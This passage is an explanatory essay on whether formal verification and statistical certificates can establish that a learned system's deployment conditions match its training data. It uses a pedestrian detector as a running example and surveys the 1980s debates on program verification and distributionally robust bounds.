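# Can formal verification certify that a learned system's deployment environment matches its training?

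## What would have to be certified

Formal verification uses mathematical or mechanical proof to establish that a described system has a stated property in every case the description allows. Engineers have long applied it to circuits and conventional programs, and researchers now apply it to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting numerical weights to fit examples. Unlike a sorting routine, a learned program is accurate only to the extent that the inputs it meets in use resemble its training examples, and its code does not specify that resemblance. Anyone who deploys such a program would like a certificate of the resemblance, meaning a checkable statement, backed by a proof or a statistical procedure, that it holds under stated assumptions. Researchers disagree about whether formal methods can supply one, partly because they mean different things by resemblance.

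### A pedestrian detector in a new city

A pedestrian detector is a neural network that receives an image from a car's camera and returns a box around each person in view. A company might train one on footage from some cities and sell cars that drive in others. Statisticians treat the footage as a sample from a *training distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible image together with its correct boxes. The *deployment distribution* does the same for the images the detector receives in the new cities. Any difference between the two is a *distribution shift*. The *deployment environment* is the part of the world in which the car drives. It is wider than either distribution because it includes people who react to the car, for instance by stepping into the road more readily once they learn that it always brakes.

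Differences between training and deployment are a practical concern. In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026) warn that real driving footage may contain too few pedestrians for reliable detection in varied conditions. They found camera-based detectors more robust when they mixed computer-generated scenes into the real training images. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on an annual contest for verification software, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a network that learned to read traffic signs from German images. It classified 96.45 per cent of German signs correctly, 88.17 per cent of Belgian signs and 81.50 per cent of Chinese ones, even though its designers had removed the foreign sign types with no German counterpart.

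### What a proof about a network covers

Verification of a network needs a set X of admissible inputs and a property ψ that the output should have. Writing the network as a function f, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the task as deciding whether

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

A test checks one input, while a proof covers every input in X, usually infinitely many. A verifier is a program that looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property, and proves the property by showing that no counterexample exists. Researchers most often study local robustness, which requires that the system give the correct answer for every image that can be made by changing each pixel of one image, whose correct answer is known, by up to a small amount ε.

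A program can cover infinitely many inputs at once by computing with intervals. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer of the network computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Both results must lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them together, interval arithmetic puts the total between −4 and 4. The true range is −2 to 2, because the total is 2x₁. The bound is loose, but it contains the total for every allowed input, so anything that follows from the bound holds for all of them. If the bound is too loose to settle whether a property holds, the verifier can split the input region into smaller pieces and compute again.

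For a pedestrian detector, somebody has to choose ψ. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) uses a strict definition, under which a detection is safe if the predicted box strictly contains the pedestrian's labelled box, since a car that never enters the predicted box then cannot hit the pedestrian. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, and evaluates the method on finding runways during a landing approach. The 2026 contest included a reduced object detector for 52-by-52-pixel images. The verifier had to show that at least one box still finds the same object under any bounded disturbance of the image.

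The tools are good at such problems. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. But networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025).

The choice of X matters more for the new city. The contest's traffic-sign track consisted of 45 problems, built from three networks, three German test images per network and five sizes of disturbance. A proof for any one problem covers only images close to one German photograph. Belgian and Chinese signs lie outside all of these sets, so a verifier could solve all 45 problems and the gap between 96 and 82 per cent would remain.

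Another set of problems in the same contest is called "real-world distribution shifts", which sounds much closer to what the car company needs. A second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and X is a small ball of settings for that generator. A proof covers every slanted digit that the generator can produce from those settings. The proof does not establish whether people's slanted handwriting looks like the generator's output.

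### Why an accuracy figure assumes a common source

Developers offer a second kind of guarantee, a measured accuracy with a margin of error. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) describes the protocol behind it. The learner receives examples drawn independently from one fixed but unknown distribution and returns a prediction rule. New cases then come from the same distribution. Examples drawn this way are called *independent and identically distributed*, or i.i.d.

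To estimate the rule's error rate, the developer holds back some examples and counts the mistakes on them. For the detector, an image counts as a mistake if the detector misses anybody in it. Each held-out image then behaves like the toss of a biased coin, with the true error rate as the probability of a mistake. If the developer did not use the n held-out images in choosing the detector, the probability that its true error rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). With 10,000 images and a margin of two percentage points, this bound is e^(−8), about 0.03 per cent.

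This is a strong result, but it applies only to the distribution that supplied the held-out images. Seldin describes two ways it can fail. First, the examples may not be independent. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one drive are worth far fewer than ten thousand independent examples. Second, the new cases may come from a different distribution, in which case the measured error estimates the wrong quantity, however many images were used. Deployment can itself cause this second failure. In Seldin's example, a program predicts congestion on a network link, and its predictions stop being true if operators reroute traffic in response.

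### How the new city can differ

*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) splits the claim that the deployment distribution q\* equals the training distribution p\* into two parts. Each input must be as frequent in deployment as in training, q\*(x) = p\*(x), and the correct answer for each input must have the same probability as in training, q\*(y|x) = p\*(y|x).

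Under *covariate shift*, only the distribution of inputs changes. The new city has more rain, more umbrellas and darker winter afternoons, but a person under an umbrella is still a pedestrian, and any given image has the same correct boxes as in the training city.

*Conditional shift* is a change in the correct answer for a given input, or in that answer's probability. It can come from different labeling conventions. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in how scenes look from changes in how datasets name, split or merge their categories. If the training cities' annotators counted a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and the new city's rules class the same person as a cyclist, the same image has two different correct answers. Conditional shift can also occur under the same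 rules, because the cities themselves differ. A dark upright blur beside a bus stop might nearly always be an advertising column in one city and nearly always a waiting passenger in another.

Real changes often mix the two. Cho gives the example of a model that learns to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms in the winter of 2021, when the disease was rampant, and then overestimates its likelihood in 2024, when it is much rarer. The same arithmetic applies to the detector. Suppose that a certain blur is four times as likely in an image patch with a pedestrian as in one without. If half of all patches contain a pedestrian, a patch with the blur has an 80 per cent chance of containing one. If only one patch in ten does, the chance is about 31 per cent. Pedestrians look the same in both places, but the difference in how common they are changes both how often the blur appears and how likely it is to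 indicate a pedestrian.

Cho proves that no training method can protect a detector against every conceivable shift. The proof uses an extreme case in which the inputs stay the same but the probabilities of the answers are reversed, so that wherever "pedestrian" had a probability of 90 per cent in training, it has 10 per cent in deployment. The better a detector has learned the training cities, the worse it performs after this shift, and only a detector that had learned nothing would be unaffected. Any guarantee about deployment therefore has to exclude some deployment distributions in advance.

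### Measuring the difference

One way to exclude them is to limit how far the deployment distribution may lie from the training distribution. A common measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose 70 per cent of the training images show clear daylight, 20 per cent rain and 10 per cent night, while the figures for the new city are 50, 25 and 25 per cent. The largest difference is for the event "rain or night", which has a probability of 30 per cent in training and 50 per cent in deployment, so the distance is 0.20. The measure ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

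The measure is convenient because a mistake by the detector is an event. If the distance is 0.20, a detector that errs on 3 per cent of images in training errs on at most 23 per cent in deployment. But this inference needs the distance between the full distributions, over images together with their correct answers, and comparing the weather gives only a lower limit for that. Two cities with identical weather could be at a distance close to 1 if their buildings differ so much that hardly any image from one could have come from the other. Cho's reversed answers show the same problem even when the images don't differ. The distance is 0 over images alone, but 1 over images with their answers if each image had only one possible answer before the reversal.

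### From the model to the street

Both kinds of guarantee, the proof over a region and the accuracy with its margin, belong to a model and its design data. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on machines that sense and act in the physical world, give a rule for carrying such results over to a real machine. They call a property of the model and the data used to design or verify it an *abstract guarantee*. An *operational guarantee* is a claim about the real system in its real environment. An assumption connects the two:

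abstract guarantee + assumption linking model to world ⇒ operational guarantee.

For the detector, the model is the network as a mathematical function, and the design data are the footage from the training cities. The real system is a car with a particular lens, mounting and processor. The environment is whatever streets, weather and people the car meets. An engineer can establish the abstract guarantee at a desk, but the assumption is about all four together, so inspecting the network and its footage cannot settle it.

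If the assumption fails, the operational guarantee is no longer justified, but it may still be true, much as the German network still classified most Belgian signs correctly.

Li and colleagues give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption. It means that what the system observes in operation follows the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. They require an assumption to be satisfiable, meaning that some possible situation makes it true, and falsifiable, meaning that some possible finding would refute it. A statistical test for shift could refute this one. Their definition does not require an assumption to be provable, and they remark that established frameworks treat assumptions as provable statements "rather than interfaces to the inherently informal world". The positions in this debate differ on whether "no distribution shift" can nevertheless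 be proved, either in full or in a weaker form that still supports a useful guarantee. David Hume raised the underlying doubt in the eighteenth century, when he asked what entitles anyone to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones.

### Four senses of "match"

The weaker forms matter because "training and deployment match" can mean at least four things, and proving one rarely proves another.

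| Sense of match | What it would mean for the detector | Who aims at it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical distributions | Every image, with its correct boxes, is exactly as likely in the new cities as in the old | Standard accuracy guarantees assume it; those who hold that proof reaches only models deny that anyone can prove it of the world |
| Bounded distance | The two distributions differ by no more than a stated amount, for example a total variation distance of 0.05 | Those who prove a bound for every environment near the training data |
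| No difference that a given set of tests can find | Samples from the new cities pass every test on an agreed list | Those who certify accuracy from samples of the deployment data |
| Deployment inside declared conditions | The car meets only conditions on a written list, such as dry roads, daylight and speeds below 50 km/h | Those who prove safety within a formal description of the environment, and those who monitor assumptions in operation |

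Advocates of probabilistic assurance, who seek a justified degree of confidence that the failure rate is below a bound, belong in more than one row. They usually work within declared conditions, called an *operational design domain*, but they also need future driving within those conditions to resemble the tests and past driving they count as evidence.

If the training and deployment distributions were identical, they would satisfy any bound on the distance between them, and any shift a test reported would be a false alarm. Declared conditions limit which inputs can occur but not how often. Both cities can lie inside "dry roads in daylight" while one is sunny nine days in ten and the other overcast nine days in ten. Average accuracy in the sunny city may not carry over to the overcast one, but a proof that the detector works for every input in the declared set would, because it does not depend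 on how often each input occurs. This makes worst-case proof very attractive to anyone worried about covariate shift.

Such a proof also requires someone to describe the declared set as a region X that a verifier can handle, and "daylight" is much harder to write down as a set of images than "within ε of this photograph". It takes the correct answer for each input as given, so if the new city classifies the person pushing a bicycle differently, the detector can be wrong even when every image lies inside X.

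## The view that a proof reaches only the model

A proof about the pedestrian detector starts from things somebody has written down: a region X of images, the correct answer for each image, and the network's weights. The new city is not among them. Computer scientists and philosophers worked out this objection in a 1980s dispute about ordinary programs, and it applies to learned programs with little change.

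### A false alarm in Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The station's radar signals were in fact reflecting off the moon, which had just risen. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) argued that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the alarm.

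To prove a program correct, an engineer needs a specification of what the system should do and a program that gives the steps for doing it. The proof shows that any system following the steps will satisfy the specification. But the engineer writes both in terms of a simplified model of the world that leaves out some details. If the model of the sky over Thule includes missiles but leaves out the moon, the specification leaves it out too, and a program can satisfy the specification while treating a radar echo from the moon as an attack.

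Smith therefore proposed replacing the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", since the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. Logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to models, but Smith wrote that there was no theory of how models relate to the world, which is where systems so commonly fail. For example, some traffic lights wait for a metal detector under the road to register a vehicle, and a bicycle may contain too little iron to set it off.

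More careful designers might have thought of the moon, but Smith doubted that care could solve the general problem. A contract for a refrigerator might specify its temperature, power consumption, price and volume. It wouldn't forbid the refrigerator from flinging projectiles when somebody opens the door, because no buyer would think of that. It also wouldn't cover a customer who puts a running toaster inside and complains about the temperature. People fill such gaps with common sense, which a formal specification lacks. Simulation doesn't fill them either, because programmers build a simulator from the same kind of model. A car company that tests its detector in a simulated city learns only how the detector performs in the simulation.

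Smith still saw some use in proofs. Writing one forces engineers to state their model explicitly, and they find many simple errors in the process.

### Fetzer and the verifiers

Smith worried mainly about the world outside the computer, while the philosopher James Fetzer raised a similar doubt about the computer itself. C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, had called programming "an exact science", in which pure deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal every consequence of running it "in any given environment" (reprinted in Rapaport 2012, *Can Programs Be Verified?*). Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, replied that Hoare had conflated algorithms with programs running on machines. Deduction can establish an algorithm's properties because an algorithm is a logical structure. But a running program is part of a chain of physical causes, and people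 learn what causes do from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

The article caused an uproar. In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight other verification researchers (1989) called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous", and objected that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Hoare had promised one.

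Both sides had some evidence. In a draft titled *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), the computer scientist John McCarthy described an ambitious goal for the field, which was to replace the testing of programs on individual cases with proofs that a computer can check. But the draft also lists ways in which a verified program can still go wrong: the machine may break, the manual may misdescribe the machine, the compiler or the proof checker may contain an error, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. Hoare, too, had elsewhere made an exception for the reliability of the electronics. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter, later came close to Smith's position when she wrote, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

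Taken literally, Fetzer's claim that nobody can verify a running program is too strong. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a mailing-list post, points out that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that any real program meets it. Such a proof does not help the car company, because a specification that every program satisfies gives no information about the street.

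### Barwise's reply

The logician Jon Barwise gave a more useful answer. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), Barwise argued that Fetzer had described a limit of all applied mathematics. Its results have a conditional form:

if the model fits the world closely enough, the theorem corresponds to a fact about the world.

The "if" part usually cannot be proved. Scientists come to trust a model because its predictions succeed, or because they built the thing themselves and know how it works. Both reasons apply well to computers, so their models are better than average. Anyone who rejects program verification because the "if" part is unproved should, to be consistent, reject the rest of applied mathematics too. In a letter that Barwise published the following year, the mathematician Richard Dudley gave the example of a satellite, whose orbit one can predict very accurately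 without claiming to prove that it will be in a particular place.

A conditional proof is also useful because it can rule out one class of error. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whose contribution Barwise summarises, held that a proof of correctness shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian despite a valid proof covering every image in X. The engineers can then rule out a failure of the network, as the proof describes it, on an image in X. They can focus on whether the image lay outside X, whether somebody specified the wrong answer, and whether the camera or processor behaved as assumed.

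This defence works best for the computer itself. Barwise wrote that "things are not so rosy" for the surroundings in which a computer operates. Many bugs in programs that reach general use are mismatches between someone's model of the program's surroundings and the real surroundings. A good model of a user may need to cover the user's beliefs about the program, likely desires and physical abilities. Barwise called modelling a computer or the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison. So the best reply to Fetzer involves conceding most of what Smith had said about the world outside the computer.

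Dudley had also complained that Barwise's article misquoted Hoare by leaving out the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. He agreed with Fetzer that proof is impossible for the physical surroundings, but said that it is possible for the model, though only as useful as the model's fit to the real thing.

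McCarthy illustrated the same distinction with a program that clears aircraft to land. The program's text and the properties of the programming language determine whether it issues the right clearance for each combination of inputs, so that question is mathematical. Whether the aircraft land safely depends on the sensors, the radio, whether the pilots obey, and whether there are aircraft outside the system. A mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft would make it possible to prove safe landing too, but that theory would need its own evidence.

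### The environment as a premise

Two software engineers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, turned this division into a method. Let R be the requirement, the condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. Let S be the specification of how the machine behaves at its boundary with the world, and let E be a description of how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The engineer has to show that

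E, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows by logic from E and S together.

The example in Jackson and Zave (1995), *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins. The computer receives a signal when somebody inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It cannot detect an entry, and it cannot make anybody pay. The proof therefore has to go through the pushes:

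entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

The left-hand inequality follows from E, because a visitor must push the barrier before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the first has entered. To enforce the right-hand inequality, the computer must lock the barrier whenever the number of pushes equals the number of coins, before anyone can push again. This depends on two more facts from E. A locked barrier does not move, and the hydraulic damping leaves at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least another 10 before the next push. The computer therefore has 760 milliseconds after a push to lock the barrier.

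Jackson and Zave obtained these facts by investigating the turnstile and stated them so that an observation could refute them. Suppose the damper later leaks and the gap shrinks to 500 milliseconds. A second visitor can now follow the first without paying. The program still meets S and the proof is still valid, but E has become false.

E probably cannot be formalised so thoroughly that it no longer needs observation. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains that a computer is a special case because engineers built it so that, for practical purposes, the description in its manual holds. Nobody has done this for most of the physical world, where any general statement may have an unlimited number of exceptions. E must also be true of the world after the machine is installed, and the machine can change the conditions that E describes. Jackson notes that the responses of traffic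 patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict.

For the detector, R might be that the car hits nobody in the new city, and S might be the property that a verifier has proved of the network, together with the rest of the car's control program. E must then include the assumption that the camera images from the new city lie in X or, if the company relies on a measured accuracy, that there is no distribution shift. Either way, the match between training and deployment is to the left of the ⊢ sign, so the proof assumes it and gives no reason to believe it.

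The claim that the two cities match could have been false, so any proof of it needs at least one premise about the new city, and somebody has to observe whether that premise holds. A verifier could try to derive the match from other premises, for instance that both cities have the same climate, kinds of buildings and clothing, but those would also have to be checked by observation. Sceptics about induction add that even the observations support only claims about what has already happened. Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds have more recently raised related objections to proposals for provably safe AI.

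The seriousness of this objection depends on whether the premises are easier to check than the conclusion. In the zoo example they are, because an engineer can measure the damping in an afternoon, and the proof turns that measurement into a guarantee about every visitor for as long as the damping holds. "The two distributions are identical" is a much worse premise, because it is what the company wanted to certify. "The road is dry and the car is travelling below 50 km/h" lies in between, since instruments in the car can check a good part of it. The argument therefore rules out a certificate of the environment that rests on proof alone, but not one that combines a large proof with a small, well-tested set of observations.

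### Where the bugs turn up

If this account is right, the faults in verified software should cluster in its assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used code review and testing to look for faults in three distributed systems that their developers had formally verified. A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to stay consistent with each other even when messages go missing or machines crash. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

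Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system, the network and the disk. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the distributed protocols that the developers had verified, although such protocols are notoriously easy to get wrong. They also built a toolkit that tests the boundary between verified and unverified parts and could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

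Three systems are a small sample, and bug counts don't show how often the systems fail. Still, the pattern supports both sides of the old dispute. The proofs held where they applied, as the verifiers had said they would, but the systems still failed, which Smith and Fetzer had said was possible.

Other verified software shows a similar pattern. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert, a formally verified compiler. Paulson judges from the evidence that bugs do not turn up in verified code. Paulson also asked Gerwin Klein, who works on the verified operating-system kernel seL4, what the team still tests. Klein's answer included code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof does not cover, timing, and whether the kernel's interface is the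 one its designers intended.

Paulson, who had signed one of the letters against Fetzer in 1989, thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against somebody who would give up testing altogether. But testing can miss failures that occur only under rare conditions. An experienced driver can judge from a short drive how a car will handle a hill or bad weather, but software is less predictable. Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A proof covers such a case if the model includes the conditions that cause the failure.

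The evidence only partly applies to the detector. A distributed protocol has a precise specification, and most of what it must withstand, such as lost messages and crashed machines, fits on a short list. Nobody has a comparable list of what a detector might encounter on city streets, so a larger share of the risk lies in the assumptions.

### Limits that remain when the environment is known

Mathematicians have also proved that some verification problems have no general solution. People often cite these results alongside Smith's argument, but the results concern a different limit.

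Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide whether each program will ever perform one forbidden operation, opening a safe. The gatekeeper can read the code and has no time limit, and the programs' surroundings never change. It approves a program only on finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle proves that no such gatekeeper can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe one.

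The proof uses programs of the form "run this computation, and if it ever stops, open the safe". Such a program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so a gatekeeper that could approve every safe program could also identify every computation that runs forever. Computations that stop can be identified by running them until they do. Together, these two methods would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve. Unsafe programs are easier to detect, because the gatekeeper can run them until the safe opens.

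Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as "computational, not informational". Nothing about the surroundings is uncertain, and complete knowledge of them would not help. The turnstile has the opposite problem, and solving either one would not solve the other. Its locking rule is simple enough to prove fully correct, but the guarantee can still fail because a damper leaks.

The theorem also does not rule out a proof for any particular useful program, and Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical. The question becomes decidable if the programs have a time limit, although for some programs the checker has to run for essentially the whole limit.

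Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, draws a broader conclusion than the mathematics supports. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that every sound formal theory has a complexity threshold such that the theory cannot prove, for any record, both that it complies with a policy and that its complexity exceeds the threshold. If it could, a short program could search through the theory's proofs, find such a record and print it, so the record would not be complex. Hasan infers that no verifier can certify all complex records that comply. This doesn't follow, because the difficulty may lie entirely in proving that a record is complex. If the policy is that a car's stopping distance must be shorter than the gap to a pedestrian, a checker can calculate both distances from the record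 of any scene, however complex.

A second 2026 paper, *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), combines two results. The first builds on an earlier proof that checking properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no method can be both exact and always fast unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is again a limit on computation, and it would apply even in a perfectly known city. The second result is that no fast and sound verifier can approve every acceptable system, because a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that outputs 1 whenever its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ, and that counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that only tries inputs may fail to tell them apart.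 But a formal verifier reads the network's parameters, and here the only parameter is θ, so it could distinguish the two systems.

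## Proving a bound for every environment near the training data

Many researchers in statistics and machine learning assume only that the deployment distribution lies within a stated distance of the training distribution, rather than trying to show that the two are identical. From this assumption they derive a *distributionally robust certificate*, a bound on the error that holds for every distribution within that distance. The company must choose a measure of distance and a radius, the largest distance that the certificate covers, but it does not have to know which of these distributions the new city has.

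### Adding the distance to the error

The simplest certificate uses total variation distance. Let P be the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution, both over images together with their correct answers. Let ℓ(z) be the detector's loss on case z, a number between 0 and 1. It could be 1 if the detector misses somebody and 0 otherwise. If case z has probability p(z) in training and q(z) in deployment, the average loss rises by

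Σ ℓ(z) (q(z) − p(z)).

Cases that are rarer in deployment can only lower this sum, so leaving them out gives an upper bound. In the remaining cases the loss is at most 1, so the sum is at most the total of q(z) − p(z) over all cases that are more common in deployment. That total is the total variation distance, because those cases together form the event whose probability rises most. Therefore

deployment error ≤ training error + total variation distance,

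where "training error" means the error rate on new images from the training distribution. If the detector errs on 2 per cent of those and the distance is 0.05, it errs on at most 7 per cent in the new city. Without further assumptions nobody can improve on this bound. If the new city replaces 5 per cent of the images, all of which the detector handled correctly, with images that it gets wrong, the error is exactly 7 per cent.

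The inequality also gives a minimum distance between two distributions from a measured drop in accuracy. The traffic-sign network in the 2026 verification contest was about 8 percentage points less accurate on Belgian signs than on German ones, and about 15 points less accurate on Chinese signs, so the distances from the German distribution must be at least about 0.08 and 0.15. They may well be close to 1, if one can nearly always tell which country a photograph comes from by its camera, background and lettering. At a distance of 1 the bound is still true but useless, because it permits an error of 100 per cent. The network misread only about 12 per cent of the Belgian signs.

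Total variation has this weakness because it treats two images that differ by one shade of grey as entirely different outcomes. A new camera that makes every picture slightly brighter could put the training and deployment distributions at a distance of 1, even if the detector's boxes hardly move.

### Measuring how far the images move

The Wasserstein distance accounts for the size of each change. A pairing matches training cases with deployment cases so that the pairs use up both distributions, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between partners that any pairing can achieve. For the brighter camera, pairing each image with its brightened version shows that the distance is at most the average brightening.

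To turn this into a bound on error, one needs to know how sharply the loss can change. A loss has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving an image by a distance d changes the loss by at most L × d. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) contains a short derivation. The difference between the average losses is the average difference within pairs, which is at most L times the average distance within pairs. This is true of any pairing, including the best one. So if the Wasserstein distance is at most ρ,

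deployment loss ≤ training loss + Lρ.

If the Lipschitz constant L is 0.1 per unit of brightness and the images change by half a unit on average, the loss rises by at most 0.05. The loss has to be smooth. A count of mistakes has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps from 0 to 1 when an image crosses the detector's decision boundary.

Many papers also set the distance between two cases to infinity if their correct answers differ, so that each image keeps its answer as it moves. The certificate then covers only environments where every answer is exactly as common as in training. If half of the training patches contain a pedestrian but only a tenth of those in the new city do, the distance between the training data and the new city is infinite, and no finite radius covers the new city.

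The other difficulty is that L becomes extremely large for deep networks, as Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) observe in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*. With L = 1,000, an average change of 0.00005 units adds 5 percentage points to the bound.

### An adversary who pays for every change

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, found a way to compute the worst case without a single constant for the whole network. Their result rests on an equation between two ways of writing the worst average loss:

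sup { E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] : W_c(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } = inf { γρ + E_P₀[φ_γ(θ; Z)] : γ ≥ 0 }.

On the left, θ stands for the network's weights, Z for a random case and ℓ(θ; Z) for the loss on it. P₀ is the training distribution, and P is any candidate for the deployment distribution. The function c(z, z₀) measures the size of the change from a training case z₀ to another case z, usually as the squared distance between the two images. W_c is the Wasserstein distance based on c. E_P means the average under P, and sup means the largest value, or the limit if no value is largest. The left side is the worst average loss within radius ρ of P₀. Nobody can compute it directly, because there are infinitely many candidates for P.

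The right side avoids searching over distributions. Imagine an adversary who may alter each training case but pays a price γ per unit of change. The adversary's best net result on one case is

φ_γ(θ; z₀) = sup { ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀) : z any case }.

One then averages this over the training distribution, adds γρ, and minimizes the total over γ, which is what inf means.

The right side is an upper bound on the left. By the definition of φ, the loss on any altered case z is at most φ_γ(θ; z₀) + γ c(z, z₀). Averaging over the pairing of P₀ with P that minimizes the average of c makes the second term at most γρ. This holds for every γ ≥ 0, so one may choose the γ that gives the smallest bound. Proving that the two sides are equal takes longer.

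The remaining difficulty is finding the adversary's best alteration. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the function the adversary maximises has a single peak, and ordinary hill-climbing finds it. But a high γ corresponds to a small radius, so Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for "small to moderate" robustness. They trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and it classified at least 99 per cent of the test images correctly. Their comparison of the certificate with actual worst-case performance omits the term that accounts for having only finitely many examples. They acknowledge that with this term the bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

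### Certificates that treat the network as a black box

Kumar and colleagues avoided the Lipschitz problem by adding noise to the input. Before classifying an image, their system applies a random transformation to it, such as a random change of colour balance. Consider an image and a slightly recoloured copy. After the random recolouring, the two produce heavily overlapping distributions of images, so any classifier at all must have similar average accuracy on both. The total variation bound makes this precise for each pair, and averaging over the pairs extends it to whole distributions. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a Wasserstein distance of at most ε, the accuracy falls by at most

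erf(ε / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. A shift one-eighth as large as σ costs at most 5 percentage points, and a shift as large as σ at most 38. More noise therefore gives a wider certificate, but the classifier has to work on noisier images.

They tested the method with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One version keeps a single colour channel, chosen at random, and has a certified accuracy of 87.1 per cent for colour shifts of any size, presumably because rescaling a channel leaves the pattern within it unchanged. Certifying a whole distribution takes about 25 seconds.

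This result is impressive for colour, but it does not extend to a new city. The distance between two images is the size of the colour change that turns one into the other, or infinite if no colour change does. Recolouring an image of a street in the old city does not produce an image of a street in the new one, so the distance between them is infinite. Kumar and colleagues leave weather and facial expressions to future work.

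Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, needed even less information about the network. They measure shift by the Hellinger distance H, where

H² = 1 − Σ √(p(z) q(z)).

Like total variation, it runs from 0 to 1. If e is the training error, ρ the radius and s = ρ²(2 − ρ²), then for radii that are not too large,

deployment error ≤ e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(s e(1 − e)) + s(1 − 2e).

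The formula uses only the network's error rate, so the network can be of any size.

The choice of distance measure can change the bound considerably, even for the same shift. In the earlier example, the cities differ only in their shares of daylight, rain and night, and the total variation distance is 0.20. For a detector with a 2 per cent training error, the total variation bound on the deployment error is 22 per cent. The Hellinger distance for the same shift is about 0.16, and it gives a bound of 13 per cent.

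Weber and colleagues calculated certificates for large image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and for language models on restaurant reviews and sentence pairs. They describe the ImageNet results as the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind at that scale. They also made 100,000 random changes to the mix of classes in two of the datasets. The bounds held, though the actual errors were clearly below the worst case.

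A further experiment shows that the worst case can happen. In training, the digits 0 to 4 were green and the digits 5 to 9 red, and the classifier had to tell the two groups apart. In the shifted data the colours were swapped, so a classifier that relied on colour failed. If a tenth of the deployment images have swapped colours and the classifier gets them all wrong, its error is 10 per cent. The Hellinger distance is then about 0.23, and the bound is also 10 per cent.

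### Proofs about learned fog

All these certificates concern average accuracy. A verifier can instead prove that a network gives the right answer for every variation of a particular image, if someone can describe the variations mathematically. Fog has no simple equation, so Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained a second network to learn a description from data.

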